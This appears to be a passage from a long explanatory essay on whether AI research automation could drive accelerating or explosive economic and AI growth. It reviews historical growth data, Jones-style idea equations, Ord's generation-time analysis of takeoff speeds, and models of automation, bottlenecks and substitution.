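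In the rounder figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry. Hanson suggests that another such switch would make the world economy double every week to month. That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time better than the 15-year one, which would give three weeks to three months. Both ranges rest on only two transitions. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so by that comparison the next phase is overdue. But if Hanson counts the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier phase, with 16 doublings, the next phase would begin around 2075.

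Roodman's and Hanson's readings imply different kinds of takeoff. In Roodman's model, with *B* at 0.55 and no shocks, each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years, followed by 9, 6 and 4. The doubling just before a one-year doubling would take about a year and a half, so the takeoff would easily count as slow by Christiano's test. Decades of rising growth would also give people warning.

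According to Hanson, growth could look ordinary until shortly before the switch. He calculates that if the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speed of growth, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Within two more years, it might have grown a million-fold. A linear rise in growth over three years would pass Christiano's test, but a rise that came mostly at the end might not. A switch as sharp as the one to farming would leave even less time. In his preferred fit, farming largely replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry and farming helped each other.

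AI Impacts found a similar contrast when it applied Christiano's test to past doublings of any length. The Industrial Revolution passed the test, but two doublings in the early farming era appear to have failed it. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled within 24,000 years before that, though the records are sparse.

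### How far the old figures can be trusted

These four studies share much of their evidence, so an error in the shared figures would affect all of them. Kremer and Roodman took most of their pre-1900 figures from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson and AI Impacts used output estimates by DeLong (1998), who took his population figures from Kremer. The 4000 BC exception rests largely on an estimate that the world had 7 million people then and 14 million a thousand years later.

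In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that economists had apparently not analysed before, and found that the better-grounded datasets were, if anything, in mild tension with steadily accelerating growth. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. When he ran his own regression on the population figures up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth.

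Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. His arithmetic shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on them. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The standard estimates show only about a 42-fold rise over those 10,000 years, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population merely doubled between AD 1 and 1500, which a 50% error in the starting figure could explain, the same pace would have produced a hundredfold rise, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

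Even so, Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that losing this period removes only part of the evidence, and that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth has also clearly accelerated since 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel considers the data reasonably good. Garfinkel replied that population figures were guesswork for much of the world until recently, and that crops from the Americas had caused an unusual surge. He also thinks forager, farming and industrial societies differ so much that it would not be surprising if they grew at different rates.

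Roodman, in the same discussion, was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. His main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is strictly proportional to output (*B* equals one), when any *B* above zero would still give accelerating growth. He added that episodes wouldn't rule out a future explosion, because if each of Hanson's phases is far shorter than the last, the phases also converge on a date. Holden Karnofsky, whose argument about this century draws on Kremer's loop, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair, since we can't tell from the figures before 1500 whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

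The evidence that growth sped up at all is stronger. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones uses an argument from Lant Pritchett that does not rely on ancient statistics. People cannot survive below a certain level of consumption, and average income in the United States is now about 100 times that level. At 2% growth, a hundredfold rise takes roughly 230 years. If income had always grown that fast, Americans in the 1790s would have been on the edge of starvation, and their grandparents could not have survived. Growth in income per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

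In his review of Davidson's 2021 report on AI and explosive growth, Benjamin Jones doubts that this acceleration makes another one likely. Growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, but he thinks the ratio means little because it depends on a tiny and uncertain starting rate. If growth had begun at 0.03%, the same history would show a hundredfold increase. The observed rise is only about three percentage points, and reaching 30% would take another 27. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600, having seen a rise of only 0.3 points, could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. His reply shows that the size of the jump is not enough to rule it out, but doesn't show that one is likely.

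### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth in the richest economies has been steady since the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman, and rates of around 2% have been normal in the richest economies since 1900. If the growth rate increased with the size of the economy, it should have risen a great deal over that time.

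Some recent work suggests that even assuming a constant growth rate is too optimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by similar absolute amounts across countries and periods, so its percentage growth falls. For the more distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity grew linearly for long periods, with the yearly gains becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This looks more like Hanson's phases than Roodman's curve, although growth within each phase is linear and the jumps are much smaller.

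Roodman thinks the steady growth is harder to explain. In standard textbook models, growth settles at a constant rate because economists assume that technology and population grow at constant rates. If richer societies can invest more in both, growth in these models speeds up or collapses. He therefore can't rule out that the past century or two were a pause in the acceleration. But growth over that period would look the same if the acceleration had ended permanently.

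Kremer's model gives a reason for accelerating growth to end. His simple version assumes that population keeps up with technology, but people can raise only so many children. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. At first, higher incomes let more children survive. Later, as wages and education improve, parents have fewer children because time spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. This shift to smaller families is called the demographic transition.

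After the demographic transition, more food no longer led to more people. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2019. Under the relationship Kremer found between population size and population growth, a world of 7.7 billion people should have been growing by about 4% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%. New ideas still raised output, but this mainly improved living standards rather than increasing the number of potential inventors. Research funding and education made up for some of the difference, enough to sustain economic growth but not to accelerate it.

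### How AI could restore the loop

If AI could do the work of inventors, a richer economy could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. Their ideas would raise output, which would pay for still more chips. These AI researchers would do what additional people did in Kremer's model, without the fall in birth rates that comes with rising incomes.

The new loop could also run much faster. A person takes about two decades to raise and educate, whereas trained software can be copied in minutes if there is hardware to run it. Hanson expected the first machine with human-level abilities to cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. He was thinking of computer simulations of human brains, but his argument about copying applies to other kinds of AI. Computing costs have fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so a machine workforce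 would become cheaper to expand.

The comparison with population has limits. In Kremer's model people multiply wherever there is food, but companies will add AI researchers only while the discoveries are worth the cost. A million copies of one system might also pursue the same ideas, and Kremer allowed for a similar problem, that a larger population might duplicate more work. And if AI could do most of the research but some essential part still needed a person, the supply of people would still limit the loop.

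### What a fitted curve can and cannot show

The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. It had matched the past well, but the forecast failed because families became smaller, and the population figures available at the time showed no sign of this.

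Using Roodman's preferred series, the median projected date was 2031 with data only up to 2000, and adding the next 19 years of slow growth pushed it back to 2047. His projected curve reaches $500 trillion by 2037, which would have required average growth of 11% a year from 2019, but the world economy is growing at about 3% and falling further behind the curve every year.

Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900. His preferred fit implied that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it rose 37-fold. The fit gave nearly the same doubling time for the industrial phase as the full data did, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such fits are better at estimating how fast a new phase will grow than when it will arrive.

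Another acceleration would now depend on whether machines can do research, which neither kind of curve accounts for. History is more useful as evidence against assuming that growth must stay near 3% because it has for a few generations. Someone in 1700 who assumed growth would stay at its recent rate would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution. Based on the historical record, Christiano's answer to whether growth will soon accelerate is "maybe, maybe not", and he looks to the technology itself for a more definite answer.

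## The mathematics of accelerating growth

If machines did AI research, better AI would make further research faster, but the remaining problems would tend to get harder with each discovery. A short equation shows how strong the speedup from better AI must be for growth to accelerate.

### From linear growth to infinity

Let *A* stand for some measure of how capable AI is, and suppose that the speed at which *A* rises depends only on how high it already is:

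d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

The left-hand side is the increase in *A* per unit of time, and *k* is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent *r* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed goes up when *A* rises by 1%.

If *r* is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the table, *k* is 1 and every case starts at *A* = 1.

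| *r* | Formula for *A* | At *t* = 1 | At *t* = 1.5 | At *t* = 1.9 | At *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)^2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | (1 − *t*/2)^−2 | 4 | 16 | 400 | Infinite |

To get the last formula, divide both sides of d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.5 by *A*^1.5 and integrate. This gives −2*A*^−0.5 = *t* − 2, where the −2 on the right makes *A* equal 1 at *t* = 0. Rearranging gives *A* = (1 − *t*/2)^−2. At *t* = 2 the bracket is zero, so *A* is infinite.

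*A* can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *t* is in years, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 5 and the third 3.5. Each takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Roodman's model of world output works the same way, and his preferred estimate corresponds to an *r* of 1.55.

This curve has no jumps, but it becomes extremely steep. *A* takes 1.8 years to grow from 1 to 100, about two months to go from 100 to 10,000, and another week to reach a million. A smooth formula can therefore describe a very short takeoff. The takeoff's length depends on *k* as well as *r*. If *k* were 0.1, every stage would take ten times as long and the singularity would come after 20 years.

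Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to become infinitely capable. Researchers use them because their curves might fit a long stretch of progress better than an exponential does. Some factor that the equation leaves out must then start to limit growth before the date of the singularity.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists usually derive *r* from an equation for the growth of ideas. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was trying to fix a problem with earlier models, in which a larger research effort permanently raised the growth rate. The record of industrialized economies did not fit that prediction. In the notation Ord uses, Jones's equation is

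d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity.

The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for the fact that researchers can duplicate one another's discoveries or spend time coordinating instead of doing research. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68% faster.

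The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology's growth rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles. Technology would then follow the *r* = 0.5 row of the table and grow more slowly than an exponential.

Growth stays exponential only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises by 2% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 2% × *λ*/*β*, which is 3% with these invented values. In Jones's theory, the growth of income per person therefore depends in the long run on population growth.

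AI could change this because better technology would itself supply more researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the available computing power, *C*, stays fixed. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

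d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Since *δ* and *C* are constant, this is the first equation again with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1, so *λ* must be greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency raises research output by 68% through the larger workforce. This more than offsets the greater difficulty of the problems, so the growth rate rises by 19% and the next doubling takes 84% as long as the last. If the two values were swapped, *r* would be 0.75 and progress would gradually slow, even though machines did all the research.

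Under this equation, Good was too confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because full automation completes the feedback loop but does not guarantee that *λ* exceeds *β*.

Some authors report a different number for the same condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the "return to R&D", which is *λ*/*β* in Jones's equation. With the values above, this ratio is 1.5, while Ord's *r* is 1.25. Chan and colleagues use the letter *r* for their equivalent of the ratio, "returns to research effort". Both numbers pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but putting the ratio into the first equation gives the wrong dates.

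The equation also treats *λ* and *β* as fixed, but they may vary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that dies away. In one of their examples, a system has two necessary processes that each use half of its compute. If AI improves only one of them, even reducing that process's compute to zero would only double the system's overall efficiency. Progress might look explosive for a while, but it would stall until AI could improve the other process too.

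Ord also notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency. A firm could have a billion copies of a mediocre researcher. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### Computers that speed up their own progress

Genewein and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth in AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the human computer science community doubled the computing power available for a dollar every four years, and that a community twice as large would do it in two. He then supposed that somebody spent a fixed sum each year on machines that could do the same research. If *c* is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and *x*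 is the computing power a dollar buys, his equations are

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*.

Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and 0.173 is the growth rate that gives a four-year doubling. *R* is the budget. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then reach infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because the falling price of computing offsets most of the cut.

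He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and that his equations depended on inventors continuing to find radically new kinds of hardware. Even so, he thought it very likely that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how far such assumptions could be weakened before the singularity disappeared. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, progress reaches infinity at a finite date.

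Moravec thought this was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he instead made computer speed proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential. He then assumed that knowledge increased the number of computers as well as the speed of each one, so total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and the singularity returned. These two cases correspond to *r* = 1 and *r* = 2 in the first equation. He was surprised to find a singularity between these values, where he had not expected one.

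### Accelerating growth that never reaches infinity

In the first equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. As *r* gets closer to 1 the date recedes, from *t* = 10 at *r* = 1.1 to *t* = 100 at *r* = 1.01, but it never goes away. That is a peculiarity of using a power of *A*. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found an equation that accelerates for ever without a singularity, and Ord analyses a close relative of it:

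d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*.

Suppose the proportional growth rate of a quantity *A* is its natural logarithm, log *A*, which rises without limit as *A* does. Let *B* = log *A*. Then *B* increases at a rate equal to its own size, so *B* grows exponentially and *A* grows as the exponential of an exponential. *A* eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

To test any equation of the form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), add up the time *A* takes to climb each small step. At height *A* that time is 1/*f*(*A*) multiplied by the size of the step, so the total time to reach infinity is

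*t** = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the starting value to infinity.

If the total is finite, there is a singularity, provided that *f*(*A*) stays positive as *A* grows. The total is infinite for *A* log *A* but finite for *A* × (log *A*)^2, so slightly stronger feedback is enough to produce a singularity.

Growth that reaches a singularity is not necessarily faster over the periods that matter. The next table compares growth at a rate of *A* log *A*, which does not reach infinity in finite time, with growth at a rate of *A*^1.1, which does. Both start at *A* = 2.7.

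| Time | d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* | d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,618 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 × 10^23 | 930 |
| 8 | A number with 1,295 digits | 6 billion |
| 9.05 | A number with about 3,700 digits | Infinite |

The equation without a singularity gives a much larger *A* until the last instant before the other equation reaches its singularity, so the fact that *A* stays finite would be little comfort to people living through that growth.

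Ord can imagine research following *A* log *A*, where *A* is the number of AI researchers and log *A* is the productivity of each, which rises slightly as the population grows because the researchers learn from one another. But duplicated work or harder problems could easily weaken this feedback, and he would treat the case as a footnote if the equations above were all that mattered.

### Generation time

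The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback takes time. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker picks up each increase in volume about a tenth of a second late, so the sound rises in steps too short for people to notice. The steps in AI development are much longer, with Ord's examples ranging from seconds for redesigning the software that directs a model's work, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of making chips.

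He calls the time for one full round the generation time. If every round takes equally long, *A* cannot reach infinity in finite time, however strong the feedback. Suppose each round adds *A*^2 to *A*, so that a system starting at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. *A* is still finite after every round, whereas with continuous feedback, d*A*/d*t* = *A*^2, it would reach infinity at *t* = 1. *A* also stays finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

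A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Write *T*_*n* for the length of round *n* and Δ*A*_*n* for the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that

*A* has a singularity if and only if Σ*T*_*n* is finite and ΣΔ*A*_*n* is infinite,

where Σ means the sum over all rounds. The rounds must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time, and their improvements must add up to more than any finite amount.

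If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, *A* never exceeds some finite level. If the total time is finite and the improvements add up to infinity, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and *A* has passed every finite level by then.

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. Rounds of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on take 4 years in total, while the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on grows without limit. Ord uses the first sequence to simplify Solomonoff's argument. If AIs doing the research double the speed of computers in two years, they can then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing speed would be infinite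 after four years.

A modest lower limit on the generation time prevents computer speed from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth still accelerates until the generation time falls to that limit. Suppose no round can take less than three months because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 3.75 years as before, and after that computers double in speed every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year.

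According to the theorem, the length of the rounds matters far more than the gain from each. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, but this produces no singularity. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, yet this does produce one. If *A* starts at 1 in both, the first loop takes it to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes it to infinity after about 100 years, but only to about 70 by the halfway point. The theorem correctly identifies which loops reach infinity in finite time, but it is a poor guide to which takeoff would be more dangerous.

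AI progress would not come in neat rounds, because researchers do not all move in step and several feedback loops of different lengths would run at once. Ord shows that the result still holds without such rounds. If progress today depends on how capable AI was some fixed time ago, growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity.

Training is currently one of the longer parts of the loop. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

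### Why a rising growth rate is ambiguous

Suppose an important measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is accelerating, so under the first equation *r* would have to be above 1, which would mean a singularity. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, Ord calculates that *A* grows as *e*^(0.05*t*^2), where *t* is in months. It increases more than a thousandfold in a year but never becomes infinite.

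Other curves fit the same three months almost as well. If the growth rate were 1.53 × tan(π*t*/48), the first three readings would be 10.0%, 20.1% and 30.4%, and *A* would reach infinity after exactly two years. No existing measure of AI ability is precise enough to distinguish those readings from 10%, 20% and 30%.

Whether there is a singularity depends on the curve beyond the measured range, so more precise measurements would not settle the question. Feedback can be weak over one range and strong later, or the reverse. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether *r* is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink.

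Doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose each round of the loop that runs from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 takes 30 days. The doubling time falls from 30 days to 19, then 11, then 5 or 6, and continues towards zero. The generation time stays constant, but the falling doubling time could make a singularity seem imminent.

### The course Ord expects

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, a model could repeatedly redesign the software around it within minutes, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. If every round improves AI by a constant percentage, a minimum generation time would lead to four phases.

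| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | People set the pace | Exponential |
| Growing automation | AI shortens each round | Accelerating |
| Full automation | Rounds are as short as they can be | Exponential, but much faster |
| Saturation | AI approaches some ceiling | Slows to a plateau |

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of research improves AI by 50% and takes a year when people do the work. Automation then makes each round 30% shorter than the last, until a round takes a month. Over about two years, the growth rate rises continuously from 50% a year to 130-fold a year, then levels off. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, AI would be close to it a little more than two years after the acceleration ended.

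The usual way to describe saturation is to subtract a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth this gives

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*^2/*K*.

When *A* is far below *K*, the second term hardly matters. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops, which produces an S-shaped curve.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is. It could be the limit of what any intelligence can do, but Ord points out that progress might stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or when training data run out. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Researchers could not infer the height of the ceiling from the early exponential phase, because the term that eventually stops growth would still be too small to detect.

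Progress could be dangerously fast without any of these changes in the shape of the curve. If automation made research ten times as fast from one day to the next, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### How the measure changes the curve

These equations treat *A* as a number, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale affects the kind of growth researchers find. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly on this scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by 26% a year, which is exponential. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer either description.

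A rating like Elo is the logarithm of another measure. Taking the logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, and it turns accelerating growth at a rate of *A* log *A* into ordinary exponential growth. It cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a number that rises without limit also rises without limit. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends more on the choice of scale than whether it reaches a singularity does.

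The exception is when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, an AI might fail at 10% of a certain kind of task, and its failure rate might fall by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column has a singularity in year 5, and the middle column shows steady progress towards a perfect score. Both describe the same AI, which has become completely reliable at these tasks and may be no better at anything else. Ord thinks that the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the measure in the right-hand column.

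Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. The first mathematical description, published in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. It took physicists decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing physical became infinite there.

Effective compute may also be misleading. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not produce good judgment in fields without such answers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could keep getting better at making its own training efficient while growth in the rest of the economy accelerated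 much less.

Generation time avoids part of the problem, because the number of days a round lasts does not depend on how researchers measure ability. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report generation time, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from checkable answers.

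## How automation could raise economic growth, and what could hold it back

AI raises GDP only if people use it to produce more goods and services. Economists describe production in terms of labour (the work people do) and capital (the machines, buildings and software they use). An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers, so AI's effect on growth depends largely on how much labour machines can replace.

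### When capital can do all the work

A common textbook formula for output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers now have twice as many machines to run.

An economy therefore cannot grow forever just by adding machines. Suppose capital is worth three years' output, people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment then equals 8.3% of the capital stock, so capital grows by 3.3% after wear. Under the textbook formula, output grows by only about 1.1%, so capital becomes larger relative to output. Once capital is worth five years' output, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops unless productivity or the workforce rises.

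If machines could do everything workers do, labour would drop out of the formula and output would be proportional to capital:

*Y* = *a* × *K*.

Here *a* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If *s* is the share of output people invest and *d* is the share of capital that wears out, growth is

*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*.

When capital is worth three years' output, *a* is one-third. Growth is therefore 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, as before. This time it doesn't slow down, because output grows as fast as capital. If each machine became twice as productive, growth would be 0.25 × 2/3 − 0.05, or 11.7% a year.

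| Productivity of capital | Value of capital, in years of output | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3 | 3.3% |
| Twice as high | 1.5 | 11.7% |
| Four times as high | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Eight times as high | 0.375 | 61.7% |

Rising productivity therefore makes growth super-exponential, but how quickly growth accelerates depends on how fast productivity rises. Growth takes 35 years to go from 3.3% to 11.7% if productivity rises by 2% a year, but less than four years if it rises by 20% a year.

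Full automation is not enough by itself for explosive growth in this example. Even if people invested everything they produced, growth would be 28.3% at the starting level of productivity. If they saved 25%, growth of 30% would require machines that produce output worth as much as themselves in under nine months.

Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines without needing workers. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. The size of the increase depends on how quickly a machine can pay for a copy of itself, and the table gives a range from today's pace to an unprecedented one.

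### Adding research to the model

Much of the current debate goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019), which treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on things that remain hard to produce. Farming, for example, became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy.

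In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly all the work. Capital's share of income stays well below 100% because people spend so much on the few tasks that still need workers. This effect can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates most research tasks. If AI automates all production and research tasks, explosive growth becomes possible.

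With full automation, doubling capital eventually more than doubles output, a property economists call increasing returns. Twice as many machines can make twice as many goods using existing designs. They can also do more research, and every factory can use the resulting new designs at the same time.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used this property to connect AI with economic history. Machines that could replace workers would raise growth in the same way that a rising population did before the demographic transition. Davidson asked whether such machines could push growth above 30% a year before 2100.

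Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, extended his analysis and examined nine counterarguments. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but nobody should be highly confident of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods, and cites falling research productivity as one reason for doubt.

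The American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* objects that economists built these models for economies where people do much of the work. A simplification that matters little in those economies might determine the result in a fully automated one. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for a growth explosion. The objection also applies to any model that predicts steady growth in a fully automated economy, so it doesn't favour a particular forecast.

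### Research fields that speed one another up

Jones's equation for ideas treats technology as a single quantity, while Davidson and colleagues divide research into sectors in which progress in one helps research in others. For instance, faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. "Explosive" here means super-exponential, rather than above 30% a year.

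A simplified example with invented numbers shows how feedback loops that are too weak separately can cause an explosion together. Suppose software and chips both improve by 1%. In each sector, that helps researchers achieve a further 0.7%, after allowing for harder problems, then another 0.49%, and so on until the gains die out. Now suppose progress in each sector also adds 0.2% to the other, and the extra output funds research that adds another 0.2% to each. Each 1% gain then leads to a further 1.1%, so the gains keep growing.

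| Feedback included | Further gain from each 1% | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| Each sector helps only itself | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| The sectors also help each other | 0.9% | 10% |
| Higher output also pays for research | 1.1% | No limit |

In the last row, each round of improvement is larger than the one before. The threshold is a further gain of 1%, which corresponds to *λ*/*β* = 1 in the simpler equation for AI software.

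Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with only 5% of research in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, so it does not predict a singularity within six years of today.

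Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production may have the best odds partly because building more factories of an existing design doesn't require new ideas. But building them takes land, power, equipment and time, so this loop may also be one of the slowest to start.

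*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that the large boost to ordinary production depends on people deploying AI throughout the economy. If any tasks still need people, they may limit how much the rest of the economy can produce.

### How much one scarce task can limit output

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can use more of one thing to make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs people to operate on patients and nurse them.

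Suppose a society has two equally important groups of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If the first group produces *x* and the second *z*, total output *Y* satisfies

1/*Y* = 0.5/*x* + 0.5/*z*.

Both groups start at 1, so total output is also 1. The next table shows what happens when AI raises *x* while *z* stays the same.

| Output of the first group | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
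| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
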